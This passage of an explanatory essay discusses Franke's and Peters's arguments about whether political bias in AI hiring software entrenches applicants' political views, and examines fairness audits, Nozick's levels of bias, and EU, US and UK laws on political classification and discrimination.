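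Goergen and colleagues also changed what people believed about the assessor. Participants who had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition then ranked analytical qualities lower than people who expected a human assessor did. This supports Franke's premise that people adapt to what they think an assessor rewards, at least for a characteristic other than politics. It also supports the distinction between predictable and unpredictable bias, because people who don't know what an assessor prefers don't know which way to adapt.

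Some applicants may think they know which way the software leans. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs* notes that right-wing media had covered "woke AI" a good deal before its experiment. A conservative who believes those reports may expect a hiring program to favour liberals, whether or not it does. Because that person thinks the bias is predictable, Peters's argument from uncertainty no longer applies to them. They could still keep quiet about their politics, but pretending to be liberal would seem to help them more.

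The studies give less support to the idea that adapting changes what people are like. In the study with the seven-point scale, participants returned at least four days later, and some then faced a different kind of assessor. Their answers became more analytical if they switched to an AI and less so if they switched to a human. They seem to have changed how they presented themselves to each assessor, as Peters's point about the secret ballot would suggest. But a questionnaire repeated after a few days is a weak test of how years of keeping up a political role might change someone.

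Peters leaves open whether algorithmic political bias will reduce polarisation more than it increases it, and Franke does not appear to have published a response. Researchers could test the two arguments directly by telling some job applicants that a screening program favours one party, and others that it has a political bias whose direction nobody knows, then asking both groups about their politics in private several months later. If Franke is right, the first group will hold the favoured position more firmly than before, even with no employer watching, and if Peters is right, the second group will hold milder views.

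## What the argument means for fairness tests and rules on AI

Franke's commentary describes a risk, and Peters reports no proposal in it for testing software or changing the law, so its implications for both are mostly inferred. If Franke is right, the harm arises when people benefit from having a recognisable political identity, and a system can reward that while treating liberals and conservatives exactly alike.

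### A test that compares the wrong groups

Suppose a hiring system selects 30% of liberal applicants, 30% of conservatives and 10% of people whose views are mixed or unclear, although all three groups are equally qualified. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from Franke or Peters.) An auditor who compares only liberals with conservatives would find no gap, even though anyone in the third group could triple their chances by identifying as liberal or conservative.

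A test that included the third group would detect this. Auditors often divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, which here gives 1 for liberals and conservatives and one third for everyone else. In 1978, American regulators published a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below four fifths as a sign of possible discrimination, though they wrote it for race, sex and ethnicity.

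Even this test measures only outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and some of the third group then adopt a label, with half of them choosing each side. Suppose also that there are enough vacancies for the system to keep selecting at the same rates.

| | Liberals selected | Conservatives selected | Mixed or unclear selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has adapted | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
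| Half the third group has adopted a label | 375 of 1,250 | 375 of 1,250 | 50 of 500 |
| The whole third group has adopted a label | 450 of 1,500 | 450 of 1,500 | Nobody left |

The selection rates in the first two rows are identical, even though 500 people have changed either their views or just their CVs. In the last row the system passes every comparison because no applicants remain in the group it marks down. An auditor with the earlier figures could see that the third group had shrunk, but could not tell whether its members had changed their minds, hidden their views or stopped applying. Finding out would mean questioning the same people in private over several years.

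Nobody appears to have found this pattern in a working system, and Abel and colleagues found a different one among human employers, who penalised opponents more than independents. A program could still produce it by accident. For example, if it learned to give points for volunteering, campaign work for either party would raise an applicant's score. Veldanda and colleagues' comparison of Democratic with Republican résumés would not reveal this.

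The third group is also hard to define because it contains moderates, people who combine positions from both sides, and committed partisans who leave no trace online. Franke is concerned about the first two. An auditor who grouped all three together could conclude that an algorithm penalizes people for being open-minded when it is penalizing them for keeping their views private.

The now-common tests of chatbots' political leanings measure the opinions in a model's answers, whereas Franke is concerned with software that classifies people. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 language models, most of which scored left of centre. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models' answers to one such questionnaire changed substantially when they did not have to pick from a list. A model's answers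 to these questionnaires may not show whether it would rank applicants with different political views evenly.

### Applying a standard and choosing one

In another 2022 article, Franke used a distinction from Nozick's *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that helps explain why the simpler test fails. First-level bias is applying a standard unevenly, as when a bank asks only one group of customers for payslips. Second-level bias lies in the choice of standard, as when a bank asks everyone for payslips because it expects this to keep that group out.

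Franke also distinguishes biases by intention, calling a bias "discrimination" if somebody intends it to exclude certain people and "arbitrariness" otherwise. For example, pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen more often in Black patients than in white ones, presumably because their designers tested them mostly on people like themselves. Franke counts this as first-level arbitrariness. Together, the two distinctions give four types of bias, which the table illustrates with invented political examples.

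| | Intended to exclude | Not intended to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| First level: uneven application | A recruiter marks down conservatives whose records match those of successful liberals | A program trained on few conservatives misjudges them more often |
| Second level: choice of standard | An employer gives points for student activism in order to keep conservatives out | An employer gives points for volunteering because last year's program did |

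Most of Peters's cases belong to the first level, since two applicants with the same qualifications get different results because of their politics. The system that selects 30%, 30% and 10% may belong to the second level. If it gives everyone the same points for volunteering, it applies its standard evenly, and the question is whether volunteering should count at all. The auditor who compares only liberals with conservatives has also chosen a standard, but a poor one.

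Franke argues that automated fairness tools can check whether a system applies a standard evenly, but not whether anyone had good reasons for choosing it. Nozick's example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. A 1975 study found that the university admitted a much lower share of women than of men, although individual departments treated them about equally. Women had applied mainly to departments that rejected most applicants. Nozick asked whether some of those departments might have been small because so many of their applicants were women. He said that admission figures could not rule this out, though he did not claim it had happened.

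Auditors also have to choose between measures of fairness that conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 liberal applicants are suitable for a job, but only 20 of 100 conservatives are. A program accepts 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in both groups. Of the 50 liberals it accepts, 40 (80%) are suitable, compared with 16 (50%) of the 32 conservatives. An employer could call the program fair because its error rates are the same for both groups, or unfair because the accepted liberals are more likely to be suitable than the accepted conservatives. Franke cites proofs that, outside trivial cases, no system can equalise all of these measures at once.

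Some political criteria are acceptable. A party hiring a campaign manager can reasonably insist on a supporter, just as a bank can reasonably turn away people who will not be able to repay. But the party's rule still gives its staff a reason never to change their political views. Entrenchment can therefore occur without any unfairness, and removing unfairness will not prevent it if applicants still believe that the software favors some political views.

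The same article by Franke proposes partial remedies for badly chosen standards: designers should state and examine their reasons, teams should be more varied, and markets should be competitive. Competition is the most relevant to entrenchment, because if employers used programs with different leanings, no single political label would help applicants everywhere. But the people who use a product are often not the ones who buy it, as Franke observes of soap dispensers that fail to detect darker skin. Job applicants likewise do not choose the screening software, so they cannot switch to a competing program.

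Franke's commentary on entrenchment departs slightly from the rest of his work on fairness. KTH's *Publications by Ulrik Franke* lists articles from 2021 and 2024 on applying John Rawls's theory of justice to algorithms. Those articles are about how to distribute the benefits and burdens of automated decisions, while the commentary is about how such decisions might change the people subject to them.

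### Laws against classifying people by their politics

A law can forbid software from inferring people's politics, or it can forbid employers from treating people worse because of their politics. The first kind of law addresses Franke's concern more directly, since it reduces the number of settings in which people are labelled by their politics.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is partly a law of this kind. It prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as when the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the information public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveal sensitive information only by inference. In that case, the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A program that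 works out applicants' politics from their "likes" would probably fall under the same rule. Someone who posts about elections under their own name has less protection. Britain kept the rule on political data after leaving the EU.

The EU's AI Act also bans systems that categorise people from their biometric data to infer their political opinions, among other characteristics, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The law firm CMS, in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, gives the example of a system that uses biometric data to sort social media users by assumed political orientation. An employer in the EU therefore could not use an algorithm like Kosinski's to guess applicants' politics from their faces. The ban does not cover guesses based on reading habits, degrees or postcodes.

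The strictest rule applies to platform work, such as driving or delivering for a company that assigns jobs through an app. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) forbids platforms from using automated systems to infer political opinions from any personal data. The ban applies from the start of recruitment and has no exception for consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Of these laws, it is the closest to what Franke's argument would support, but it covers work where politics probably matters less than in universities or the media.

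Proxies are a problem for all of these rules. A ban on inferring people's politics would not clearly stop a program that favours certain postcodes without making any such inference. The ban might still reduce entrenchment if applicants trusted it, because they would not expect to be labelled and so would have less reason to adapt.

### Laws against unfair outcomes

The AI Act treats software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. These duties do not prohibit political classification, and they do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies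 to hiring systems.

It is unclear how far developers will have to look for political bias. The EU's main directive on equal treatment at work, from 2000, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and the Court of Justice has distinguished "belief" from political opinion. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on political opinion, but it is addressed to EU institutions and to governments applying EU law. Developers could therefore argue that the law is mainly concerned with other kinds of bias, though a cautious developer would test for political bias anyway.

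One problem with testing is that an auditor who wants to compare liberals with conservatives has to know people's politics, which is sensitive data. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems had specific permission under the European Union's AI Act to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Auditors can avoid much of the problem by adding political cues to test résumés, as Veldanda and colleagues did, so that no real applicant has to reveal their politics.

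In the United States, the federal law against employment discrimination covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not politics. The Constitution limits hiring by party for most government jobs, while the rules for private employers vary by state and locality. Washington, D.C., protects party affiliation. New York State protects certain legal political activities outside work, including campaigning and fundraising. The New York law therefore helps an applicant who volunteered for a candidate, but not a moderate who has done nothing of that kind.

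British law has a similar gap. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs, and a tribunal suggested in 2009 that a doctrine such as socialism or free-market capitalism might qualify, though support for a party would not. The tribunal also required a belief to be more than "an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information available". Someone who would change their mind if the facts changed may therefore have less protection than someone with a settled doctrine. The Act also covers the lack of a protected belief, so a moderate rejected for not being a socialist might have a claim. A separate law in Northern Ireland forbids employers to discriminate by political opinion, including in recruitment.

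None of these anti-discrimination laws stops an employer from classifying applicants by their politics. They apply only when the employer treats someone worse as a result, so they do not cover an undecided applicant who adopts the favoured label and gets the job.

### The effects of publicising bias

Peters suggests that awareness of the bias could reduce polarisation. This is most plausible when warnings are general and applicants don't know which party the bias favours. If a published audit identifies a program and the party it favours, applicants have a reason to join that party, at least until the vendor corrects the program.

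New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit, which covers sex, race and ethnicity. If the city added politics to the audit, the results might show that a tool selected 30% of applicants from each of two political sides but only 10% of those on neither side. Publishing those rates would give everyone in the third group a reason to pick a side, so the better test would reveal the problem but also make it worse for a while.

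Rules on explaining software to applicants can have the same effect. Under the European Union's directive, platforms must tell people an automated system's main parameters and their weights before a selection procedure begins. This helps applicants recognise an unfair criterion, but it also helps them adapt to it. If a platform disclosed that it gave weight to community involvement, some applicants would presumably take up community work to improve their chances.

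In a further commentary, published in 2022, Franke discussed whether transparency about algorithms can itself manipulate people. According to a reply, *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?*, Franke held that such manipulation is not necessarily good or bad, and that people can reasonably disagree about it. The reply argues that society has a duty to care about the manipulation as well as a duty to make algorithms transparent.

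As a compromise, auditors could tell the vendor and a regulator first and publish after the correction, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Applicants would then learn about a bias only when they no longer had a reason to adapt to it. But people the program had already rejected would have to wait to find out that they might have a claim. Some readers might also remember the bias but not the correction, and keep adapting to a program that no longer favours anyone.
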